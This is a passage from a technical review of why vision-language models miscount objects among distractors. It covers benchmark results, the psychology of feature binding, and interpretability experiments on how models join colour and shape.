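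The balance between missed objects and wrongly included ones differs from system to system. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for a count of one of the two kinds of object in a photograph, the four vision-language models overcounted on only 5% to 26% of the photographs, while the specialised systems overcounted on 52% to 85%. One specialised system, GeCo, found the objects well but hardly filtered them by kind. On 60% of the photographs, its answer was closer to the total for both kinds than to the correct number.

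In HoloCount, Deng and colleagues asked 250 questions about objects that were not in the picture, so any wrong answer had to be a false inclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 55.2% correctly, the lowest score of any model, while the small Qwen3-VL 8B answered 96.4% correctly. Yet on images packed with symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest exact-match score, 49%, and Qwen3-VL 8B scored zero. A model that accepts weaker evidence for an object will miss fewer targets but count more distractors. These results fit that trade-off, although two sets of unrelated pictures are not enough to establish it.

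### What happens when the look-alikes disappear

In the formula, distractors cause the errors, so removing them should help. MIMO-Bench tried several ways of making the scenes easier, testing most of them on a subset of 800 property questions. It did not test counting on the edited pictures, so the results concern how well models find one object and read its features, which a filtered count requires for every object in view.

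The researchers marked the object with a box or outline instead of describing it. The model no longer had to interpret a long phrase and find the object it referred to, but every distractor was still there. All 11 models improved, by 15.5 points on average, with gains ranging from 6.0 points (InternVL3.5 8B) to 25.5 points (Qwen3-VL 8B). The gain was larger when the original description had more parts.

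Average accuracy rose only from about 40% to 56%, and no model exceeded about 65%. Models still failed many questions about an object with a box around it. The box alters the picture, so it may cause some of these failures, but it cannot easily explain all of them.

A related experiment tested finding an object separately from reading its property, and models often failed at both. The researchers marked four candidate objects and asked six open models which one the description meant. The models chose correctly 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a single prompt asked for both the object and its property, models that picked the right object still gave the right property only 35% to 53% of the time.

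To hide the distractors, the researchers kept the description the same and changed the picture outside a square window around the target. They greyed out that area, blurred it, or used an image generator to remove only the objects in the target's category. The target kept its size and position. The table gives the gains in percentage points, and the averages are over five models.

| Change outside the window | Average, 512-pixel window | Average, 1,024-pixel window | Qwen3-VL 8B, 512 | InternVL3 14B, 512 |
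|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +11.1 | +5.8 | +16.9 | +17.1 |
| Blur | +8.7 | +5.8 | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Same-category objects painted out | +7.9 | +7.3 | 0.0 | +18.4 |

Greying and blurring remove distractors, but they also make the target stand out, so the model has less searching to do. Painting out only the similar objects comes closest to a fair test. It gave InternVL3 14B its largest gain but didn't help Qwen3-VL 8B, so greying probably helped Qwen3-VL 8B mainly by pointing out the target. However, the image generator may have left artefacts that cancelled a real benefit from painting out the objects. The gain per distractor removed varied widely between pictures, so the harm doesn't depend only on the number of distractors.

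Qwen3-VL 32B, the best model in the larger comparison, reached only 65.5% even when grey covered everything outside a 512-pixel window. Some similar objects remain inside the window, and the model still has to interpret the description.

The researchers also cropped the images to a window around each target, keeping the other objects that the description mentioned. Cropping removes most distractors and enlarges the target, so it also reduces any difficulty with small objects. Over the full set of property questions, the average accuracy of 13 open models rose from 39.5% to 48.2% with a 768-pixel crop and 48.9% with a 512-pixel crop. The same models average 76.2% on three ordinary benchmarks, so crowding and small size explain only part of their difficulty here.

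The models then chose their own crops, a crude version of the zooming tools in some newer systems. Seven models gained between 0.9 and 16.9 points. Random 512-pixel crops lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, mostly because they cut out the target, and showing the full picture again added only 1.3 points. Accuracy was 38.6% when the model's chosen region barely overlapped the target, about the same as with no crop, and 48.6% when the overlap was nearly complete. Cropping helps when a model can already roughly locate the target, which is often the hard part in a crowded scene.

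The cleanest way to isolate the effect of distractors on counting is to add them to a picture without changing the targets. Alghisi and colleagues started with pictures that held only large magenta circles, never more than nine, and added small red stars. They then made the distractors more like the targets by matching their size, then both size and shape, or both size and colour. Because the targets stayed the same, any loss of accuracy must come from the added shapes. Alghisi and colleagues report that the counts of all seven models they tested were highly sensitive to distractors.

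Higher reasoning effort gives the model more text in which to list and check objects, but it doesn't change the picture and cannot restore details that the image encoder never passed on. The researchers also tested it on counting, which they did not do with the picture edits, and the results were mixed. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash's counting score rose from 60.3 to 66.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 62.5 to 57.7, a drop within the margin of error. Qwen3-VL 8B gained 22.3 points on questions about one part of a scene but only 3.4 on counting questions overall, which is also within the margin of error.

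On property questions, one of the same two Gemini models gained 3.6 points and the other lost 0.6. GPT-5 gained much more, about 21 points on both photographs and generated scenes, when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to medium. Asking eight models to think step by step clearly improved only two of them.

Deng and colleagues found a steadier benefit in HoloCount, where a thinking mode added 10.6 to 15.4 points for all six sizes of Qwen3.5 they tried. Written reasoning should help with the sums, differences and exclusions in many of HoloCount's questions, and its scenes are mostly less crowded. Models may also fail to reason longer when a scene is cluttered. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that irrelevant objects in a picture lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer, whereas irrelevant text in the question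 lengthened it.

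## What is the binding problem, and do models have it?

Psychologists studied binding errors in people long before researchers used them to explain why models miscount. They wanted to know how the brain keeps each object's colour and shape together when many objects are in view. The best-known evidence on binding in vision-language models comes from versions of the same experiments.

### Separate codes for colour and shape

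A brain or neural network that has only separate codes for colours and shapes cannot tell a green square beside a red circle from a red square beside a green circle. Both pictures activate the codes for green, red, square and circle. The binding problem is the question of how a system can record which colour goes with which shape. Without that record, it could count the red objects and the circles in either picture, but not the red circles.

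A separate code for every combination of features, such as "red circle", would avoid the problem but require many more codes. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) used 15 colours and 15 shapes in one of their tests in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. Shared codes, one for each colour and one for each shape, cover these with 30 entries, whereas a code for each combination takes 225. Shared codes also help a system generalise, because what it learns about red triangles applies to other red objects. But they can cause interference, in which the system mixes up the features of several objects that use the same codes at once. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a model that makes binding errors must be using shared codes, since a model with a code for each combination would have no separate features to mix up.

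### What psychologists measured in people

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register colours, shapes and orientations automatically and across the whole scene at once, before joining them into objects. People then attend to one location after another, combining the features they find together at each location into one object. Features outside the focus of attention may combine at random, although expectations make some combinations unlikely, such as a blue sun in a yellow sky.

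Treisman and Gelade tested the theory with visual search, a task in which people say as fast as they can whether a picture contains a target. Six people searched cards with up to 30 coloured letters, where the distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, which psychologists call a conjunction search, the target was a green T. It shares a feature with every distractor, so only the combination of colour and shape identifies it. In the other condition, people looked for a blue letter or an S, and a single feature was enough to identify the target. The table shows how much each extra letter added to the response time.

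| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature (blue, or S) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Conjunction (green T) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |

People took about 0.54 seconds to find a single-feature target on a card of 30 letters and about 1.26 seconds to find the green T, according to the fitted lines. With only one letter on the card, the green T took no longer than the other targets. The theory predicts this, because a single object has nothing to exchange features with. The conjunction times also fit a search that checks one letter at a time. Such a search finds a target halfway through on average but must check every letter to be sure there is none, so each extra letter should add about half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent. The measured ratio was 0.43.

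People were slow in the conjunction search but seldom wrong. They missed 4.9% of the targets and reported a target that wasn't there 0.8% of the time.

Treisman and Gelade also considered whether similarity could explain the result, since the green T resembles every distractor and the blue letter resembles only half of them. They repeated the experiment with ellipses that differed only in size, asking people to find a medium one among smaller and larger ones. The target resembled both kinds of distractor, but people could find it without combining features. Search was slow, but the time did not show the linear increase with the number of items that they had found for the green T.

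These experiments gave people as long as they needed. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed people numbers and coloured shapes for only about a fifth of a second. People made illusory conjunctions, which combine features from different objects, such as reporting a small green triangle where there had been a small green circle. Treisman and Schmidt compared these errors with reports of features that appeared nowhere in the display, which point to misreading. Wrong combinations outnumbered invented features when people's attention was overloaded, but not otherwise. According to *Illusory conjunctions*, a later paper on the effect, the overloaded condition also differed in viewing time, in uncertainty about where things would appear and in how soon people could report, so the experiment does not show that attention alone made the difference. Psychologists have since found that people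 generally exchange features more often between objects that are close together.

The main challenge to the theory is guided search, developed by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues. In this account, a person looking for a green T can use colour to skip the brown letters instead of checking all the letters in an arbitrary order. This makes many conjunction searches much faster than Treisman and Gelade's. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) reanalysed data from Wolfe's laboratory and found that each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) also accepts that rising times do not prove a search is serial, but maintains that they are still informative about how it works.

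In Wolfe's (2021) *Guided Search 6.0*, people still have to attend to items, a few at a time, to bind their features into recognisable objects. But the paper drops the original theory's sharp division between effortless searches for one feature and slow, unguided searches for a conjunction. People who cannot inspect objects one by one should still find conjunctions harder, and researchers have looked for the same difficulty in models.

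### Two experiments on models

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Ultra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on visual search, using four datasets of 1,000 pictures each. Every picture had 4 to 50 distractors, and half the pictures also had a target. Two datasets used flat shapes. The target was a green circle among red circles in the single-feature version, and a green L among red Ls and green Ts in the conjunction version. The other two datasets used rendered solids, and the conjunction target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes.

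All four models made no errors on the single-feature searches, regardless of the number of distractors. On the conjunction searches, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew. Because half the pictures contained a target, guessing would score 50%. Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people forced to answer quickly, but the models were prompted to describe each shape before answering, which gave them more opportunity to inspect the objects than a person gets from a glance.

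In the second experiment, Campbell and colleagues asked the models to list every object in a scene with its colour and shape. Flat scenes had 10 to 15 objects and rendered ones 8 to 12. They measured each scene's potential for interference by counting its feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. A model that swaps the colours of the X and the yellow triangle will report a yellow X.

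When no two objects in a scene are identical, the number of triplets that each object adds is the number of others with the same colour times the number of others with the same shape. The total is the sum over all objects. The table shows this calculation for a scene of five objects.

| Object | Others of the same colour | Others of the same shape | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green X | 2 | 0 | 0 |
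| Green triangle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow heart | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green heart | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This scene has six triplets. Replacing the green heart with a blue star leaves only two, and five objects that share no colours or shapes have none. So scenes with the same number of objects can differ greatly in their potential for interference. The example picture has 270 triplets made of one red circle, one red square and one blue circle (5 × 6 × 9).

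Campbell and colleagues scored each description by edit distance, the number of corrections needed to turn the model's list into the true one. The models made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets, and more errors when there were more objects.

The triplet count measures how many features the objects share, not how many binding errors are possible. The classic illusory conjunction, in which a green square and a red circle are reported as a red square, can occur without a triplet. Edit distance has a similar limitation, since it rises when a model swaps two colours but also when it misreads lime as green or omits an object. Omissions might be more likely in scenes with many similar objects, because a model can more easily lose its place in the list.

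### From errors to a cause

The case for binding as the cause of these errors has four steps:

1. A system that uses shared codes for many objects at once will mix up features more often when the objects share more of them.
2. The models made more errors when objects shared more features, both in search and in description.
3. The number of objects cannot explain this alone, because the models found a green circle among 50 red ones as easily as among four.
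4. The errors therefore come from a failure to bind features.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else about the harder pictures could have caused the errors. In the flat version, the conjunction pictures differed from the single-feature ones in at least two ways besides shared features. They contained two kinds of distractor instead of one, and they required the models to tell an L from a T, while the single-feature search required them only to judge colour. A model that struggled to recognise small letters would have produced the same pattern without attaching a colour to the wrong letter.

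*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking models which quarter of a picture contains a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors at random rotations. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was a particular combination of colour and digit, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as distractors increased, with a correlation of −0.24. The correlation was −0.27 when all the digits had the same colour, so accuracy fell at least as consistently when there were no colours to match to shapes. Burden and colleagues treat the same-colour task as a conjunction too, because a digit is a combination of line segments. That may be right, but joining the strokes of a digit differs from joining a colour to a shape, which is what the red circles require.

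Easily distinguished shapes give a fairer test. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) repeated the conjunction search with images from Campbell and colleagues' generator. They scored models by the harmonic mean of accuracy on pictures with a target and accuracy on pictures without one, so a model that always answers "absent" scores 0, although its ordinary accuracy would be 50%.

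| Objects | GPT-4o, flat scenes | GPT-4o, rendered solids | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flat scenes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rendered solids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Both models did much better on the solids. If the flat scenes used Ls and Ts and the solids were spheres and cubes, as in the original experiment, the letters probably cause a large part of the drop in scores on flat scenes. Scores on the solids still fall as objects are added, so a binding failure is still possible.

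The two tasks also differ in which scenes are harder. In the same tests, rendered scenes were easier to search than flat ones but harder to describe. GPT-4o's descriptions had an average edit distance of 7.91 on rendered scenes and 1.94 on flat ones. If a single weakness in binding caused both results, one would expect the same scenes to be harder in both tasks. Lighting and overlap may make solids harder to describe for reasons other than binding.

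### Testing the other explanations

The most thorough controls are in *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), which showed 1,250 people and three small Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking turned off, and Gemma 3 27B) the same pictures of 4 to 256 objects. The target was always a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the rendered version. The nine conditions differed only in the distractors.

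When the distractors were all blue, the models erred less than 5% of the time at every size. When they were yellow circles, so that only shape identified the target, the models were still highly accurate, though errors rose moderately in the larger rendered scenes. When the distractors included both yellow circles and blue squares, errors rose with the number of objects, and with a third kind of distractor they reached 40% to 50%. The models could therefore tell squares from circles and yellow from blue, but failed when they had to use both. This is much better evidence for a binding failure than the search for Ls and Ts.

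The controls also count against two simpler explanations, long answers and crowding alone. The models replied with a single digit, 0 or 1, and the yellow circles were packed just as closely as the mixed distractors. Crowding may still contribute when features are shared. Each of Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens would cover about 8,100 pixels of these pictures, more than three times the area of one of the squares, so several objects could contribute to one token. This would matter little if they were all yellow, but the model could mix up the features of a yellow circle and a blue square.

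Image resolution matters less than one might expect, at least for strong models. Wick blurred pictures of a red T among red Ls and black Ts until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 generated more reasoning text on the most heavily blurred pictures, but it generated at least as much on the sharp originals as on the mildly blurred ones. If it had been working only to make out the letters, it should have needed the least text for the sharp pictures. Claude generated too little text to show a pattern.

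The most serious rival to the binding explanation is that models habitually give one answer when a picture gets difficult. Binding errors should mostly cause false alarms, because a model that swaps colours and shapes among 64 blue squares and 64 yellow circles will report a yellow square that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in their simplest conjunction test, where at the largest size the models were wrong on more than 50% of the pictures without a target and on at most 9% of those with one.

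In the rendered version of the hardest conjunction, however, the models did the reverse, missing the target up to 79% of the time when it was present but almost always answering correctly when it was absent. They also missed about half the targets among 255 textured yellow squares, a search that depends on a single feature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to answering "present" or "absent" when a picture is too complex. A low score on a conjunction search therefore does not establish that a model has bound features wrongly, especially when the low score comes from misses.

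The same caution applies to the weaker models in Wick's test. Nearly all their errors were misses, so GPT-4o, which scored 50% on pictures of 32 letters, must have answered "no" almost every time. A model that mistakenly combined the colour of red Ls with the shape of black Ts to report red Ts would have answered "yes" too often.

The triplet account explains only some of Zhang and colleagues' results. It correctly predicts that adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares makes the search harder for models, because each blue circle can form triplets with a yellow circle and a blue square. But the models' false-alarm rate also exceeded 50% in the largest pictures without blue circles, which contain no triplets of different objects when the target is absent. People found the version with blue circles easier. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to guidance by colour, because adding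 blue circles while keeping the total number of objects fixed leaves fewer yellow objects to check. The models appear not to guide their search by colour in this way.

Studies of models' internal workings support a role for interference. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that attention in Qwen2.5-VL 7B went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced binding errors to failures in how models index objects by position.

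### Whether newer models still have the problem

Wick's June 2026 experiment includes the strongest models in any of these search studies. Each model looked for a red T in pictures of 4 to 32 letters, and all were perfect when the distractors were black Ts. The table gives each model's accuracy on the conjunction search with 32 letters, from 50 pictures per model.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
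| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking enabled | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each of the three 98% results corresponds to one error. The strongest models' accuracy therefore shows almost none of the collapse that Campbell and colleagues found, at least for pictures of up to 32 clean letters. Campbell and colleagues used up to 50 distractors, and Zhang and colleagues up to 256 objects, so newer models might still fail when there are more objects.

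The difficulty still shows in GPT-5.5's effort. Wick counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates before it answers, as a rough stand-in for response time. For GPT-5.5, each extra letter added about 5 tokens when the target was present, whereas single-feature searches added at most half a token per letter in any model. Unlike people, GPT-5.5 used fewer extra tokens per letter when the target was absent (about 3) than when it was present. It may stop early when it decides there is no target, or use extra tokens to confirm one it has found.

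Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same accuracy with a median of about five tokens per picture. It evidently doesn't need to write out an inspection of each letter to solve this search, though we can't tell from the token count what the model computes internally. It could also fail badly when searching for a single feature. When asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, it was right on only 51 of the 100 pictures without a tilted bar and reported one in the other 49. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same pictures. False alarms can therefore come from something other than binding, even in a strong model.

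Wick also included a small filtered count, in which the two strongest models counted one to four black Ts among black Ls in pictures of up to 32 letters. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, with no significant tendency to overcount or undercount. Every letter was black, so the models had to filter only by shape and could not attach a colour to the wrong letter. The test also stopped at four targets, the point at which models in MIMO-Bench began to undercount.

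## Where inside a model are colour and shape joined, or lost?

A wrong answer to a search or counting question does not identify which part of the model failed. To find out, researchers read the model's internal vectors and change them while it runs. This requires the model's weights, so the evidence comes from small open models such as Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. Outside researchers cannot examine GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in the same way, although those models now do much better at conjunction search.

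### Two ways to represent a red L

In a shared code for colour and shape, also called a compositional code, the vector for an object is the sum of a pattern for its colour and a pattern for its shape. If *r* stands for red, *g* for green, *l* for the letter L and *t* for the letter T, a red L is *r + l* and a red T is *r + t*. In a conjunctive code, each combination of colour and shape has its own pattern, unrelated to the others. The table compares a red L with each of four letters, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.

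| Compared with a red L | Compositional code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Red L | 1 | 1 |
| Red T | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green L | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green T | 0 | 0 |

The value of 0.5 assumes that the four basic patterns have the same length and are unrelated to one another. Then *r + l* and *r + t* share one of their two parts.

A compositional code lets a model apply what it learns about *r*, the vector for red, to every red object, but objects interfere with one another when their vectors are summed. A red L and a green T add up to *r + l + g + t*, and so do a red T and a green L. Under a conjunctive code, the two sums would differ. With a compositional code, the interference doesn't arise as long as the model keeps the objects' vectors separate, for example in different visual tokens, so it matters where in the model they are summed.

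### The code in Qwen2.5-VL

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested which of the two codes Qwen2.5-VL 7B resembles. They showed it pictures of a single letter (L, T, H or E) in red, green, blue or purple, with the letter at each of 81 positions. For each of the 16 combinations of letter and colour, they averaged the vectors of the patch that held the letter, then calculated how similar each average was to all the others. They compared this 16-by-16 table with the ideal table for each code. Averaged over the model's layers, the correlation was 0.93 with the compositional table and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

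A purely compositional code would produce almost exactly the same 0.63, so this correlation is little evidence that the model also uses conjunctive coding. The two ideal tables resemble each other because both contain a 1 wherever a combination is compared with itself. With four colours, four shapes and the values used above, their correlation is also 0.63. The compositional table also fit the other two models better than the conjunctive table did, though both fits were looser. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3 12B.

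This analysis shows that the model's patterns for different objects overlap. It can't show that the overlap causes errors, because each picture held only one letter. Averaging over 81 positions also removed information about where the letter was, which matters a great deal.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-VL attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Attention weights set how much information one token takes from each of the others. Each picture had 50 letters: the target, 16 or 17 distractors with its colour, 16 or 17 with its shape, and 16 or 17 with neither. Haputhanthri and colleagues interpret the result as interference between overlapping codes. Attending to half-matching letters could also be a reasonable first step in a search, as it is in guided search by people. It does harm only if the model then fails to reject those letters, which can't be determined from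 attention weights alone.

### How models look up an object by its position

Qwen2.5-VL can describe simple scenes correctly, so it must have some way of keeping objects apart. Assouel and colleagues found one in a related model, Qwen2-VL 7B, in 2025, and extended the result to seven open models in the version published in 2026. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that named all but one, and the model had to name the missing shape and its colour. If the picture has a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the caption mentions the first two, the answer is "green triangle".

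The work falls to attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information from one token to another. In Qwen2-VL it takes three steps:

1. While the model processes "red square" in the caption, heads in layers 12 to 16 match those words to the picture and retrieve the position of the square.
2. At the last word of the caption, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position that the caption has not yet covered. At this point the model's vector indicates where the missing object is, and holds very little about its colour or shape.
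3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use that position to read the colour and shape from the visual tokens located there.

Assouel and colleagues call this position a position ID. It identifies an object without describing it, like a row number in a table. In the Qwen models, an object's ID depends on where the other objects are. A shape in the centre of the canvas had a different ID when it was the lower right of four shapes than when it was the upper left. The LLaVA models showed this dependence less clearly.

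On this account, the model joins "green" and "triangle" by reading both from the same position, rather than storing "green triangle" as one item. To count red circles, it would have to retrieve several positions at once in the first step, and only those where both words match. Assouel and colleagues did not test a filtered count.

### Changing the position and watching the answer

A model's vectors can contain an object's position without the model using it. The most direct proof that a model does use it came from pictures of four shapes, each a different colour, and a question about the colour of one of them. Each visual token has a key, which determines whether attention heads read from it, and a value, which is the content they receive. Assouel and colleagues edited only the keys, using the average difference between keys at two positions to swap the position information of two shapes.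 If the model finds colours by position, it should then report the other shape's colour.

In Qwen2-VL, it did so 93% to 99% of the time when they made the change in layers 21 to 28, depending on which two shapes they exchanged. The change was much less effective when made only in earlier layers or in all layers at once. This fits the third step, in which the late layers do the reading.

A similar edit worked on computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals against realistic backgrounds. Assouel and colleagues subtracted the average vector for one position from the output of the relevant heads and added the vector for the other. The models then switched to the other animal more than 79% of the time, for all seven models and all three groups of heads. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried different edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best setting.

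### Do binding errors come from lost positions?

Models make more binding errors when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared the models' position IDs with and without shared features. In one set of pictures, each of nine shapes had its own colour and form. In the other, the nine shapes had only three colours and three forms between them, so each shared its colour with two others and its form with two others. The position signal was weaker when features were shared, both where the model processed the caption and where it selected the missing object.

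They then tried to repair the signal by recording the position-selecting heads' average output for each grid position on pictures with distinct features, and inserting it while the model processed pictures with shared features. The table shows the share of missing objects that each model named correctly. The last column shows how much of the gap between the two kinds of picture the repair closed.

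| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the 2025 version, Qwen2-VL's accuracy with 16 shapes was 79% for distinct features and 59% for shared ones. A similar repair raised accuracy for shared features to 70%, closing about half the gap.

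Some improvement is expected, because the inserted vector gives the model the location of the correct answer. But Qwen2.5-VL 7B still got 38% of the shared-feature pictures wrong, compared with 10% of the others. The remaining gap may arise because an averaged vector is a crude substitute for a real position ID, or because the model still reads the wrong features at the right location. Lost positions therefore account for some binding errors in these models, but the experiment doesn't show that they account for most.

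Assouel and colleagues tested counting by asking Qwen2.5-VL 32B to list the objects in pictures of three to eight coloured shapes and then give the total. Accuracy fell to zero when they switched off the 250 heads, out of 2,560, most involved in the position mechanism, but stayed near 70% when they switched off the 500 least involved. This shows that listing objects depends on those 250 heads, though a model that answered with a number straight away might count in some other way. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could select which objects to count, because every object belonged in the total.

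### Where the position signal comes from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced the position signal back to the visual tokens. They showed five open models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. Small classifiers, called probes, could recover each object's place in the order almost perfectly from the visual tokens, before the language part of the model had processed them. Tokens in the empty background also carried the signal, in strips aligned with each object.

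These background strips affected the answers. When Cui and colleagues swapped the tokens of the left and right squares between two pictures, Qwen2-VL 7B's answer did not reliably change, but when they also swapped the strips around the squares, the model switched to the colour on the other side. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) also found that the visual tokens with the strongest effect on an answer often lie outside the object in question.

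Assouel and colleagues changed answers by editing only the objects' tokens. They altered the keys in the layers where the model reads off features, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced whole vectors and left the neighbouring background, which still indicated the old order. The results seem to conflict, but both are compatible with a model that receives position from a wide area and uses it to select particular tokens.

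The language part can also rebuild the order on its own. When Cui and colleagues removed the position signal from the visual tokens, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing, and a new signal appeared in the middle layers.

The encoder's signal is often too weak in real photographs. On 2,687 photographs with questions about which object is to the left of or above another, strengthening the position signal in all visual tokens raised accuracy from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL 2B. Adding random vectors instead raised it only to 57% and 65%. Cui and colleagues chose the strength for each question, which inflates the gains, but accuracy still rose when they set it on one group of questions and tested it on another. Colour and shape may respond differently.

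### How much binding does an image encoder keep?

None of this measures whether the encoder's output contains enough information to say which colour goes with which shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, defined a quantity for it. Let F be a list of yes-or-no entries for every feature (is anything red, is anything a circle?) and O the same kind of list for every combination (is there a red circle?). Let Z be the model's vectors for the picture, and let H stand for uncertainty, measured in bits. The binding information in Z is

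I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

the amount by which the vectors reduce uncertainty about which combinations are present. Some of that reduction comes merely from knowing the features, so a stricter version subtracts it:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

In the example picture, F records that red, blue, circles and squares are all present. Seven sets of colour-shape combinations fit this: two with two combinations, four with three, and one with all four. If the sets are equally likely, 2.8 bits of uncertainty remain, which only binding information can remove.

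The measure does not test everything a filtered count needs. O records only that there is at least one red circle, so a representation could score 100% without distinguishing five red circles from six. In that respect, the measure is closer to a test of visual search than of counting.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict O from Z to estimate the remaining uncertainty. A probe's average error, in bits, cannot be lower than the true uncertainty, so the resulting estimate of how much information Z holds about O is a minimum that better probes could raise. Their main pictures contained 18 coloured shapes drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which leaves 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the combinations. They first tested DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained without text.

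| What the probe reads from DINOv2-Large | Type of probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token is a single vector for the whole picture, so it has to hold all 18 shapes at once, and it loses more than half of the binding information. The rest is hard to read with a linear probe, which adds up evidence for red and evidence for circles and so can't tell a red circle from a red square beside a blue circle. A quadratic probe can multiply the two kinds of evidence, and it recovers far more.

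A probe that can select which patch tokens to read recovers almost everything when given all of them. It still gets about 0.9% of its yes-or-no answers wrong. With 64 possible combinations, that is a little over one wrong answer for every two pictures.

Huang and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with CLIP, whose larger version is the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The figures measure binding information beyond information about the features themselves. For this comparison, the probes read the summary token together with an average of all the patch tokens, so the figures measure only the binding information left after pooling.

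| Encoder | Flat coloured shapes | Rendered solids | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel input | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel input | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

No encoder is best in every case. CLIP kept more binding information on every dataset when it received a larger image. Less binding information survived when objects blocked one another from view. In rendered scenes, DINOv2's figure fell from 58.7% with a high camera to 45.0% with a low one, where objects overlap more.

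### Missing from the encoder, or unused by the language part?

Vision-language models normally receive the patch tokens, not just the summary token, so the 92.2% suggests the encoder preserves most of the information they need. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same argument using a small trained selector that reads the final patch tokens of a frozen encoder. If the selector finds a combination that an average over all the tokens misses, the encoder represented it and the averaging lost it.

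That result may not carry over to a working model. Huang and colleagues tested the full set of patch tokens only for DINOv2, on flat shapes that didn't overlap. They read the encoder's output directly, whereas many models then merge neighbouring patches. A merged token that covers a red square and part of a blue circle could add their patterns together, and a compositional code would then no longer show which colour belongs to which shape. They also caution that a trained probe may find information that the model never uses.

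The language part of a model can't restore information lost in the encoder or in merging from the tokens it receives. It can also fail to use information that does reach it, and there is good evidence that this happens. The repair by Assouel and colleagues changed only the language part, not the visual tokens. The inserted vector indicated a place but no colour or shape, so for the pictures the model newly got right, it must have used features that the visual tokens already held and that it had previously failed to find. The repair closed 11% to 50% of the gap, which is a rough minimum for the language part's share of the loss in those models.

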